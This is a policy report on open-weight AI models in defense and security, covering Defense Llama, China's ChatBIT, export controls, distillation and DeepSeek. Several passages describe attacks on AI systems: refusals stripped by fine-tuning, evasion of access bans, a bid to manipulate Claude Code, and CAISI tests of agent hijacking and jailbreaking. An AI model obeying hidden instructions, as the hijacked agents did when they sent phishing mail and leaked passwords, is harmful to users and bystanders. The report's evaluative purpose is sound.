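| Scale AI | Fine-tuning it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities |
| Oracle | Condensing aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians can diagnose faults faster |
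| Lockheed Martin | Writing code, analyzing data and improving business processes |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft | Hosting it on secure clouds for sensitive government data |
| IBM | Supplying it to security agencies in data centers and clouds they manage themselves |
| Deloitte | Building tools for civilian agencies and nonprofits |
| Accenture Federal Services, Anduril, Booz Allen, Databricks, Leidos, Palantir, Snowflake | No specific job |

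Contractors mostly used open-weight models for office work. Lockheed Martin put Llama into LMText Navigator, an internal tool that more than 40,000 employees were using to search and summarize large amounts of company data on Lockheed's own machines (Lockheed Martin 2024). Steven Walker, the company's chief technology officer, praised Lockheed's experience with military customers, while the announcement's only argument for open source was in a quotation from Clegg.

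Meta gives Llama away, so its interest in the deal was largely political. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, doubted that Meta had assembled so many partners in a few days in response to the Reuters report, but thought it wanted to head off the kind of reaction the report drew. Members of Congress were already citing the report as a reason for export controls. Clegg argued that the world would settle on one open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, and that the standard should be American. He may be right, but foreign developers will choose a model for its quality and price, whether or not Lockheed uses it to write code. The partnerships probably helped Meta more directly, by giving several large defense suppliers a reason to oppose restrictions.

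In September 2025 Meta extended the exception to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, gave familiar practical reasons for using Llama, such as keeping data in-house and fine-tuning on secret material, which apply to any good open-weight model. Meta said it would consider adding more countries in consultation with the US government. It was therefore permitting military use country by country, although people in those countries could already download the models.

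### Defense Llama

Scale AI, which began by labeling training data for other companies, offered the most ambitious product, Defense Llama. Dan Tadross, who ran Scale's federal work and was a Marine Corps reservist, told DefenseScoop that the company built it because ordinary models refused too many military questions, even on classified networks where only approved officials could use them. He said an officer who asks for help with an exercise and gets the answer "You should seek a diplomatic solution" will slam the laptop closed.

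Scale AI adapted Llama 3 in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model to imitate good answers to many sample questions. Scale's *Defense Llama* (2024) lists military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy among the training material. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the developer trains it toward the ones they prefer. Scale used this mainly to adjust tone. The intelligence agencies already had style guides, so Tadross's team wrote its examples to match them.

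Security analysts had warned for two years that anyone could cheaply strip the refusals out of a published model. Scale did roughly that to make Defense Llama, which it sold to the government. The technique is the same whoever uses it, so the argument over open weights often comes down to who the user is. Unlike a downloaded copy, Defense Llama was available to officials only through Scale's platform, Donovan, inside government systems. For them it worked much like a closed product, which mainly Scale was free to alter.

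There is little public evidence of how well Defense Llama performs. Scale reported testing it on benchmarks specific to the Defense Department, according to Maginative's *Scale AI and Meta Introduce Defense Llama*, but its launch announcement gave no scores. In the demonstration for DefenseScoop, Tadross put the same questions to Defense Llama and an unnamed commercial model, which tested their willingness to answer but not their accuracy. Asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure with the least damage to a civilian building nearby, Defense Llama gave a long answer that raised factors such as distance and the hardness of the target, while the other model declined.

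The Intercept (2024) showed munitions experts a similar exchange from Scale's advertising, and they found the answer close to useless. The answer recommended a 500-pound penetrating bomb that Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb technician, said the United States does not have. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said no American targeting team would use a language model this way. Scale replied that the exchange was hypothetical and did not represent how the deployed model would respond, and it added a caption reading "for demo purposes only". The advertisement is therefore poor evidence of how the product performs, though Scale had chosen it to promote the product. Scale did not say whether military customers used the tool in the way the advertisement showed.

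Tadross thought the risk of not adopting such tools was greater than the risk of adopting them carefully. This argument applies to language models in general. OpenAI announced its own limited arrangement with the Pentagon the same day, for a closed product on unclassified systems.

Meta already owned part of Scale, its showcase partner, when Defense Llama came out. In June 2025 Meta raised its stake to 49% in a $14 billion deal and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). Scale continued to seek government work, and that September it announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $100 million.

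### Palantir and Anduril

Palantir sells software that connects AI models to customers' data, but it does not train frontier models. It competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to be the platform through which governments use AI. It had also delivered Anthropic's closed models to federal agencies for more than a year, according to *Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision* (Holmes, Muppidi and colleagues, 2026). The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in February put that business in doubt.

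In June 2026 Palantir launched a product built on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models. An agency can run these models on an isolated network, train them on its own data and keep the resulting weights, according to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, then said on television that the leading AI labs charged too much and that corporate customers were getting "no value" from their tools (Axios, *The revolt against U.S. AI labs*, 2026). A month later he wrote to shareholders that Palantir's customers had refused to become "vassals" of language models (Financial News, *Palantir CEO Says Closed AI Is "Bourgeois"*, 2026).

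Karp's most serious point, according to Webull, was that some customers fear a laboratory will learn from their data, build the knowledge into its own model and then compete with them. An open model on the customer's own machines prevents this because the laboratory never sees the data. A closed model on an isolated server can prevent it too, if the contract is strict enough. But an agency that owns its weights may still depend on Karp's company, Palantir, for the software that controls who sees which data and puts the model to use.

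Karp also told The Information, a technology news outlet, that some government customers had recently switched from companies such as Anthropic to Nvidia's open models, but he would not name them. If he is right, some may have switched only because the Pentagon had ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic, not because they wanted an open model.

Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, worked with developers of both open-weight and closed models. A month after Meta named it as a Llama partner, Anduril agreed to combine its hardware with OpenAI's most advanced models to defend against drones (Axios, *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*, 2024). It was also working with Meta on headsets and other wearable equipment for soldiers. In March 2026, its founder, Palmer Luckey, argued that elected governments, not the companies that sell AI, should decide how the military uses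 it (Angelo, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, 2026). Open weights would serve that principle, but so would a closed model whose seller imposed no conditions. Either would also serve Luckey's commercial interest in components that work without another company's permission.

### General Marks's essay

James "Spider" Marks, a retired major general who once commanded the Army's intelligence school, criticized closed systems in a Fortune essay published on July 23, 2026, *there's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*. Marks (2026) argued that no commander would accept a weapon or communications network with a single point of failure, and that a closed model's owner can change or withdraw it overnight. Armed forces can run open-weight models on their own servers, check them for security and keep using them whatever happens to the supplier. Marks wanted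 the United States to "fast-track" such models for itself and its allies.

Fortune's author note lists his Army career and his work as a CNN analyst but not his business roles. According to Academy Securities' *Advisory Board*, he is head of geopolitical strategy at Academy, an investment bank, and president of The Marks Collaborative, which trains corporate leaders. Neither is an AI business, and neither role gives him an obvious stake in open weights, but readers should have been able to judge that for themselves.

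The essay's strongest point is about the risk of losing access to a model. Anthropic had switched off two models the month before, though it did so under a Commerce Department order. Marks's remark about single points of failure supports having several suppliers, which the Pentagon could do with closed models. His claim that the military can audit open weights needs qualifying, because weights are much harder to audit than source code. Marks also said that Anthropic was campaigning against open-weight models, which its chief executive denied four days later.

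### The letter and the alliance

The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an effort led by Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, came out the next day with 25 signatories, including Palantir. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, and by August the letter had more than 200 signatories. They included seven of Meta's fourteen partners from 2024: Amazon, Databricks, IBM, Microsoft, Palantir, Scale and Snowflake. The other seven, Accenture, Anduril, Booz Allen, Deloitte, Leidos, Lockheed Martin and Oracle, had not signed.

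The divide fits what the companies sell, with a few exceptions.

| Company | Main business | What open weights do for it | Signed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Chips | More models create more demand for chips | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Cloud computing | Customers pay to run them | Yes |
| Palantir | Software built around models | Provide a part it can adapt and replace | Yes |
| Scale AI | Adapted models and AI services | Provide a free base to build on | Yes |
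| Lockheed Martin, Anduril | Weapons | Help with internal work, or serve as one component of many | No |
| OpenAI, Google | Closed models, with some open ones | Put pressure on their prices | Yes |
| Anthropic | Closed models | Put pressure on its prices | No |

Oracle, which sells cloud computing much as Amazon does, did not sign. Not signing is weak evidence of opposition; Lockheed, for example, had praised its own Llama project. Some smaller defense suppliers did sign, including Defense Unicorns and EdgeRunner. Stone reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026) that generals and investors had been calling small military AI companies since the Pentagon dropped Anthropic.

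Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position. OpenAI's and Google's positions are harder to predict this way. Both publish some open-weight models, so a ban would have hurt them too, and the letter did not commit anyone to release a model.

Besides asking for no restrictions, the signatories wanted the government to give startups and researchers more computing power and to invest in shared training data. They also defended distillation as a normal technique and asked officials to pursue unlawful copying through narrow legal measures. Many of them benefit from cheap, strong models, no matter how developers make them. They are right that the military already relies on open-source software, but that precedent applies only partly to model weights.

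On July 27 Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* announced a second group, which would share open security tools and find and fix software flaws. Its members included Palantir and the French defense contractor Thales, but not Anduril, Lockheed, Booz Allen or Leidos. The alliance asked policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its main evidence was one good example of openness helping defenders, the intrusion at Hugging Face, where the security team turned to a Chinese open-weight model after closed ones refused to analyze the attack.

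The alliance also said that the risks of misuse are real but "not unique to open systems". This sounds like the marginal-risk argument, but the alliance did not try to measure how much risk openness adds.

### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei answered the letter on Anthropic's website on July 27, three days after its release. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect his own industry from competition but do nothing about hostile governments or terrorists. He most feared that an authoritarian state would build the strongest AI, which it might train in secret and never publish.

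Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. All three would suit Anthropic commercially. The first two would slow its Chinese competitors, and a testing requirement is easier for a rich company to meet than for a small one, although he wanted to exempt less capable models. Critics quoted by The Next Web said Anthropic had not signed because open weights competed with its business.

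He disagreed with the signatories on fewer points than the critics implied. He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in some uses. He rejected the claims that publishing weights necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favors defenders. His counterexample was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly weaponize a virus with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense takes years. In cybersecurity, a defender can sometimes fix a flaw the day someone finds it, so the alliance's evidence from Hugging Face does not bear on his biology example.

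For security work, Anthropic instead gives vetted organizations early use of its cyber models without handing over the weights. This keeps dangerous capabilities away from most attackers, but it lets Anthropic choose which defenders get access, a dependence that Marks and Karp objected to. The alliance also called for "rigorous evaluation" of models but, unlike Amodei, did not ask the government to require testing before release.

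## Did open weights help adversaries?

Chinese military researchers adapted Llama and described the results in their own journals, but nobody has shown that China's armed forces put any of this work into service. The adversary access argument for restricting open weights holds only if a rival obtains American weights, gains something from them that it could not have built or bought elsewhere, and turns it to military use, and if a restriction could prevent this. Rivals plainly obtained the weights, and they probably gained something from them in 2023 and 2024, when American open models were among the best available. It is much less clear that a rule against publishing weights would have stopped them. The example that critics cite most often began with a model that Meta had not released to the public.

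### ChatBIT

In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Reuters, November 1, 2024), Pomfret and Pang reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Llama. Their main source was a paper that six researchers had published in a Chinese defense journal in June 2024. Three of the six worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University and two at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body.

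*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) deals with intelligence gathered from public sources such as news sites, not with open-source software. The researchers said existing language models invent too much for military analysts to rely on them. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on them.

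Reuters identified ChatBIT's base model as Llama 2 but dated it to February 2023, when Meta announced the original LLaMA. Llama 2 came out that July. The paper's abstract names LLaMA-13B, so the team almost certainly used the original. Meta let anyone download Llama 2, but it shared the original weights only with approved researchers, and those weights later leaked. It is unknown how the ChatBIT team got its copy. A law that only barred companies from publishing weights would not have covered Meta's limited release of LLaMA, so it might not have kept LLaMA-13B from the PLA.

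*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) cites the ChatBIT paper in explaining low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of fine-tuning a model with less computation. A language model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers, and full fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA keeps each table W as Meta trained it and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA, and training adjusts only B and A. In LLaMA-13B, a typical table has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold about 82,000 numbers, or 0.3% as many.

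Zhang and colleagues tested ChatBIT against Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American university researchers had built on the same LLaMA model. They used BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE, on scales that normally run to 100. These gains are small, and the measures are a poor choice for a team worried about invented facts, because an answer can share most of its words with the reference answer and still get the key fact wrong.

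Cheung, who studies Chinese military technology at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives two examples from the paper. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. An analyst with a search engine could have answered that question. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese method for judging how much a weapon adds to combat power.

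Reuters reported that ChatBIT had outperformed models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, which made ChatBIT sound close to the best in the world. Nobody measured ChatBIT against GPT-4, and Cheung's account shows that the 90% figure was a claim about Vicuna.

Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that developers use to train large models. So little data could not have produced a strong model on its own, but the ChatBIT team started from a model that Meta had already trained on about a trillion tokens. Critics of open weights worry that small teams can build on someone else's expensive work in this way.

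The researchers did not say whether the PLA was using ChatBIT. They described planning, training simulations and command decisions as uses to explore in future. China's Defense Ministry did not respond to Reuters, and Meta called any PLA use of its models unauthorized. John Supple, a Pentagon spokesman, said the department recognized that open-source models had benefits and drawbacks and would keep monitoring competitors' abilities, but he did not call for restrictions.

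### Other military work on Llama

ChatBIT was one of several projects, and Cheung found others in Chinese journals and conference papers. For *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) searched PLA articles, patent applications and purchasing records for uses of generative AI in intelligence work.

| Who did the work | Model | Purpose | How far it got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
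| Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), an aircraft maker | Llama 2 | Choosing settings for an AI agent that learns to jam enemy radar | Scores rose by 25 to 31% in a simulation |
| An institute of NORINCO, a state arms maker | Llama 2 70B | Controlling simulated forces in training exercises | Conference paper |
| National University of Defense Technology | Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B | Processing satellite images | Patent application |
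| Academy of Military Science | Llama, BLOOM and three Chinese models | Writing Chinese news briefs from English websites | Patent application |
| Police researchers, including in Yueqing | Llama | Summarizing incidents and sorting reports | Under study |

AVIC's project is the closest to combat. Its researchers trained an agent in simulation, by trial and error, to send out signals that confuse an enemy's radar when an aircraft is under attack. Llama 2 set the overall parameters while the agent made quick adjustments. This improved the score in a simulated fight, but in a real one the enemy would change its radar in response.

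Cheung concluded that adapted versions of Llama were improving China's national defense, but the papers do not establish that. One of Cheung's headings describes Llama-based models as "deployed" for policing and electronic warfare, but the text below it describes studies and a simulation. Haver more cautiously judged that parts of the PLA had probably bought generative AI for intelligence work, but that nobody could tell how widely it would be used or how well it would work. Haver also warned that the companies selling these tools have reason to exaggerate.

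*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These requests show what the PLA wanted to buy, and a supplier could meet many of them with any good model, American or Chinese.

By late 2024 the PLA could choose between Llama and Chinese open-weight models. That October the Ordnance Science and Research Academy, which belongs to NORINCO, applied for a patent on a language model meant to help at every stage of intelligence work. It proposed starting from ChatGLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu and Tsinghua University, and training it on data including intercepted signals, satellite images and reports from human sources. Another NORINCO institute had presented its work on Llama 2 two months earlier. Geng Guotong, who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper, led the Academy of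 Military Science's patent application that December, which mentions ChatGLM and Alibaba's Qwen as well as Llama.

Haver found that the PLA very likely moved quickly to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025. A Chinese contractor claimed to have supplied the PLA with an intelligence model based on one of them. If the claim is true, the published evidence of actual military use is stronger for DeepSeek's Chinese models than for Llama.

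### What Chinese companies took from Llama

Along with the weights, Meta released a description of LLaMA's architecture, the arrangement of layers and calculations that the weights fit into. Reusing the weights saves a company the cost of training a model. If it reuses only the architecture, it can skip some of the experiments needed to find a design that works, but it must still buy chips and train its own weights.

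Chinese companies used both Llama's weights and its architecture, but the leading ones seem to have relied more on the architecture. In November 2023 the Beijing startup 01.AI released Yi, which used Llama's architecture but had weights that 01.AI trained itself. Withers described this kind of borrowing to NTIA. Because 01.AI still needed chips to train Yi, borrowing the architecture did not get around the chip controls as completely as downloading weights would have.

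Closing the weights would not have prevented adversaries from copying Llama's architecture, because Meta had described it in a research paper and most of its features came from earlier papers by other researchers. To stop such copying, the US government would have had to restrict research papers too. Harris and colleagues at Gladstone had considered this and conceded that it might be unworkable.

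William Hannas, lead analyst at CSET, told Reuters that there was no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar", pointing to the close collaboration between Chinese and American scientists. CSET had counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general artificial intelligence. This is a good argument against trying to contain ideas, but a weaker one against controlling weights, because scientists can share methods without sharing a model's weights, which can cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

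Llama probably saved Chinese developers time. They had their own models, such as ChatGLM and Qwen, but they learned from Llama while improving them. Nobody has produced a credible estimate of how much time they saved. By November 2024, McBride thought Chinese companies had matched the best American open models, and the benefit of borrowing one had shrunk.

### The ENFORCE Act

Congress came closest to acting on concerns about adversaries' access to AI models in May 2024, six months before the ChatBIT story. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act with John Moolenaar, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild. McCaul complained that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could block chip shipments to China but lacked clear legal authority to block the export of AI systems.

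The *ENFORCE Act* (2024), a bill in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, defined an AI system to include its weights. Its description of a covered system largely followed Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but also included systems similar to models that had unexpectedly shown dangerous abilities. Commerce would have had a year to write a final definition with the State, Defense and Energy departments. The president could then have required Americans to get a license before exporting a covered system or helping others develop one.

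Posting weights online makes them available abroad, so opponents of the ENFORCE Act asked whether publication would count as an export. The bill's sponsors said it would not. McCaul told his committee that BIS could control closed systems "without stifling U.S. innovation or affecting open-source models", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). A coalition letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, made the same case, noting that BIS already exempted open-source technology from export controls.

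In a letter to the committee, the American Civil Liberties Union and three other groups (ACLU, 2024) warned that the exemption might not cover many open-weight models. It applies only to software that the public can pass on without restriction, and many of these models, including Llama, come with limits on use. The groups asked Congress to instruct BIS to include them. They also raised the First Amendment, citing a federal appeals court's 2000 ruling that source code is protected speech, though they acknowledged a debate over whether weights are. They said they knew of no evidence, beyond speculation, that AI appreciably increased the risks listed in the bill.

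The bill's wording gave them some reason to worry. It would have let the president require licenses even for items "not subject to control" under the existing export law. A later administration could have read that phrase as covering published weights, whatever McCaul intended.

The committee approved the bill on May 22 by 43 votes to 3. LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) records no action after that vote, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

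Fortune reported that McCaul responded to the ChatBIT story that November by calling again for the bill, to "keep American AI out of China's hands". But in May he had promised that it would leave open-source models alone. Its sponsors had also said that it would give BIS no authority over existing systems, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *ENFORCE Act* (2024). LLaMA-13B, the model behind ChatBIT, was more than a year old when they introduced the bill, so the bill would not have applied to it even if Congress had passed it immediately.

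### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration was considering export controls on closed models while Congress debated the bill. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, told Axios (2024) that such controls would hurt companies like OpenAI and help open developers like Meta get ahead. Mittelsteadt also thought software would be too hard to track once it left the country.

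Commerce went ahead anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* came out on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. A model fell under the control if it met all of these conditions:

- Its developer had not published the weights.
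- The developer had used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It was more powerful than the best open-weight model.

An exporter needed a license to send such weights to any country. Commerce would normally approve exports to a list of close allies and refuse the rest, according to *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. An exception let companies based in the United States or those allied countries move their own closed weights to most of the world. The rule also covered some weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

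Commerce exempted open weights partly because published technology falls outside the export regulations altogether. It also judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being, since the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. In announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also said that the world could not realize AI's full benefits without the active participation of allies and partners, including foreign companies and research institutions.

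The comparison with the best open model applied the idea of marginal risk to export law. A rival who can download a better model for free loses nothing when Commerce blocks the sale of a weaker one. For example, Commerce would control the weights of a private model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations. If Meta then published a stronger model, that control would lapse, and Meta would not need anyone's permission to publish.

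This made the control sensible for closed models, but it let developers of open models determine how much the rule covered. The rule did not limit how powerful a published model could be. Issued a week before DeepSeek published R1, it left open models alone because of the gap between them and closed models, but did not specify what Commerce would do if that gap disappeared.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It told BIS not to enforce the licensing requirements, which were due to start on May 15, and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule therefore had little time to affect anyone's weights, and there is no public evidence that a rival lost access to a model because of it.

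*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) recounts that Washington first applied export controls to specific AI models in June 2026, with a short-lived order to Anthropic. The Commerce Department feared that users could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. The argument about adversary access had thus led to a bill whose sponsor said it would spare open models, a rule that exempted them, and an order against a company that does not publish its weights.

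### Copying closed models

US security agencies say Chinese companies copied much of what Claude and GPT-5 can do, although the weights of those models are not public. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*).

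To distill a model on this scale, a developer sends it many questions and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the model reveals, as training material. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique. They objected to its scale and to how the companies got around bans on access from China. The companies used resellers known as "transfer stations", which make requests hard to trace, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. If an American provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another.

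According to the agencies, Alibaba sought skills in software engineering and customer service, while StepFun sought skills in coding and autonomous tasks. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and argued that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it excluded the cost of the data. They did not estimate how much weaker the Chinese models would have been without distillation. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The billions of tokens obtained through distillation are few compared with the trillions used in basic training, but a strong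 model's answers are unusually good material for later training in skills such as reasoning and coding.

Some of the advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later still. DeepSeek could have used them for updated versions but not for the original R1. These discrepancies do not refute the charge, since the list also includes older models such as GPT-4o, but they are a reason to be careful with the details.

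If the agencies are broadly right, China's best companies could learn from American models even when the weights were private, which weakens the case for restricting open weights to hold back China. Several of these companies also published the models they built, so anyone could download skills that had come partly from closed American models. Moonshot's list of sources includes more than a dozen closed models and one open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so it evidently thought the closed models were worth the extra effort.

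The agencies still advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, so that the copied material is less useful. A provider can take these steps only while it controls the model.

Distilling a model also takes far more resources than downloading one. The copier needs a capable model of its own to train, the chips to train it and continued access to the original. Alibaba has all of these, while a terrorist group or the army of a small country probably does not. The advisory is good evidence that closed weights do not stop China's leading laboratories from copying a model's capabilities, but it is much weaker evidence about hostile groups that could use a strong model only if someone gave them one.

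### The case for restriction

The evidence about Llama comes from weak models. LLaMA-13B could not have done much for any army, so its failure to change the military balance doesn't show what a far stronger model would do. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose export controls on AI models, concede that a model with strong hacking abilities could give a hostile group real advantages against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. When a model's weights are published, users can remove the safeguards themselves.

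The lack of evidence for military use is also weaker evidence against such use than it seems. Cheung and Haver could study only what Chinese researchers and companies made public. A tool that worked well in the field would probably be secret, and Meta cannot see who runs its models. Critics of open weights still need evidence for their claims, but NTIA's advice to wait for more evidence assumed that it would appear in time.

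*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access, a more practical alternative to a general ban. Developers could share more capable models once they had shown the models were safe, and would withhold or limit those that posed a credible threat of misuse. The diffusion rule, by contrast, exempted every published model, no matter how dangerous. The proposal would also put the burden of proof on developers, which NTIA had declined to do. The difficulty is deciding how a developer could show that a model will stay safe after strangers have fine-tuned it.

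Graylin and Rosenwasser think denying access backfires because it teaches foreign customers not to depend on American companies. They point out that Z.AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, the day after Commerce's order against Anthropic, and advertised it as free of borders. Z.AI could not have built a model overnight, so the order influenced its marketing at most. Their objection also applies mainly to controls on models that customers already use, since a limit on publishing a new model would not take away anything they rely on.

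A limit on publishing weights would help most when an American developer is about to release a model much more capable than any already available to download. Meta came close to that position with LLaMA in 2023 and again with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, when Chinese laboratories had more to gain from American weights than they did later. By December 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, and a rival could download them without breaking any American rule.

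## Why did concern shift to Chinese open-weight models?

Concern shifted because the best open-weight models were no longer American. While Meta led, officials asked how much Chinese laboratories gained from its weights. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, they also had to ask whether American agencies, companies and allies should run Chinese weights. By December 2026 Congress had ordered the Pentagon to stop using DeepSeek's models, but American companies could still run Chinese models outside government work.

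### DeepSeek R1 and the first bans

Concern began to shift in November 2024, the same month as the ChatBIT story, when DeepSeek announced a preview called R1-Lite. It solved 52.5% of a set of advanced mathematics problems, compared with 44.6% for the previous leader, OpenAI's o1-preview. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) described a reversal in which readers who had just learned of China exploiting American openness now saw a Chinese company giving its own work away.

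The full R1 came out on January 20, 2025, under a licence with almost no conditions. DeepSeek also offered it through a free app and website, and within a week the app topped the download chart in Apple's American store. The first bans targeted this service. The Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek for work or in private, and the Pentagon began blocking the website after some of its staff had already used it. NASA, Texas and parts of the Commerce Department soon banned DeepSeek from government devices. These orders did little about copies of R1 on American servers, such as the one Microsoft was offering by the end of January.

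Senator Josh Hawley had criticized Meta over the LLaMA leak. According to Just Security, he later introduced a bill to ban the import and export of AI models, including open ones, between the United States and China. Congress did not pass it.

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2025, accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China and of altering or suppressing more than 85% of its answers on subjects such as democracy and Taiwan. It also accused the company of copying American models and using some 60,000 Nvidia chips, some of which it may have obtained in breach of export controls. The report's recommendations focused on chips. It treated DeepSeek as a single threat, listing the data complaint, which concerns the app, alongside complaints that also apply to a downloaded copy of the model.

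Congress closed that gap for the military in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The act ordered the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and restricted contractors' use of it on defense work, with exceptions for purposes such as research. The ban depends on who made the model, so it covers a copy of R1 on an isolated American server as well as the app.

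### Data sent to Chinese servers

The evidence that DeepSeek put users' data at risk is strong, but it concerns the company's online service rather than the model weights. DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, where the law requires companies to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories that anyone on the internet could access. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was passing user information to Beijing's surveillance apparatus, but published no proof.

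Running the weights locally avoids this problem, as Daniel Remler of CNAS acknowledged in his August 2026 essay for Just Security. He also warned that the programming tools Cursor and Windsurf had integrated models from Zhipu, so "Chinese systems" might process millions of fragments of American code a day. But that code would not reach Zhipu if the toolmakers ran the models in American data centers.

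Larger models are harder to run locally, though. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even rounded to four bits (half a byte) each, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 40 top gaming cards. Most small users will therefore rent access to the model, and if they rent it from Moonshot, their data goes to a Chinese company after all.

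### Flaws and slant in the weights

Running a model locally does not change what its developer trained into it. The best evidence on this comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. Remler, then at the State Department, recalled that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release but that Commerce's leaders withheld the results for months.

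In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1). It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. One American model also cost 35% less on average than a DeepSeek model for similar performance.

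CAISI then tested the models against agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. In jailbreaking, the user words a request to get past the model's refusals. With one common technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

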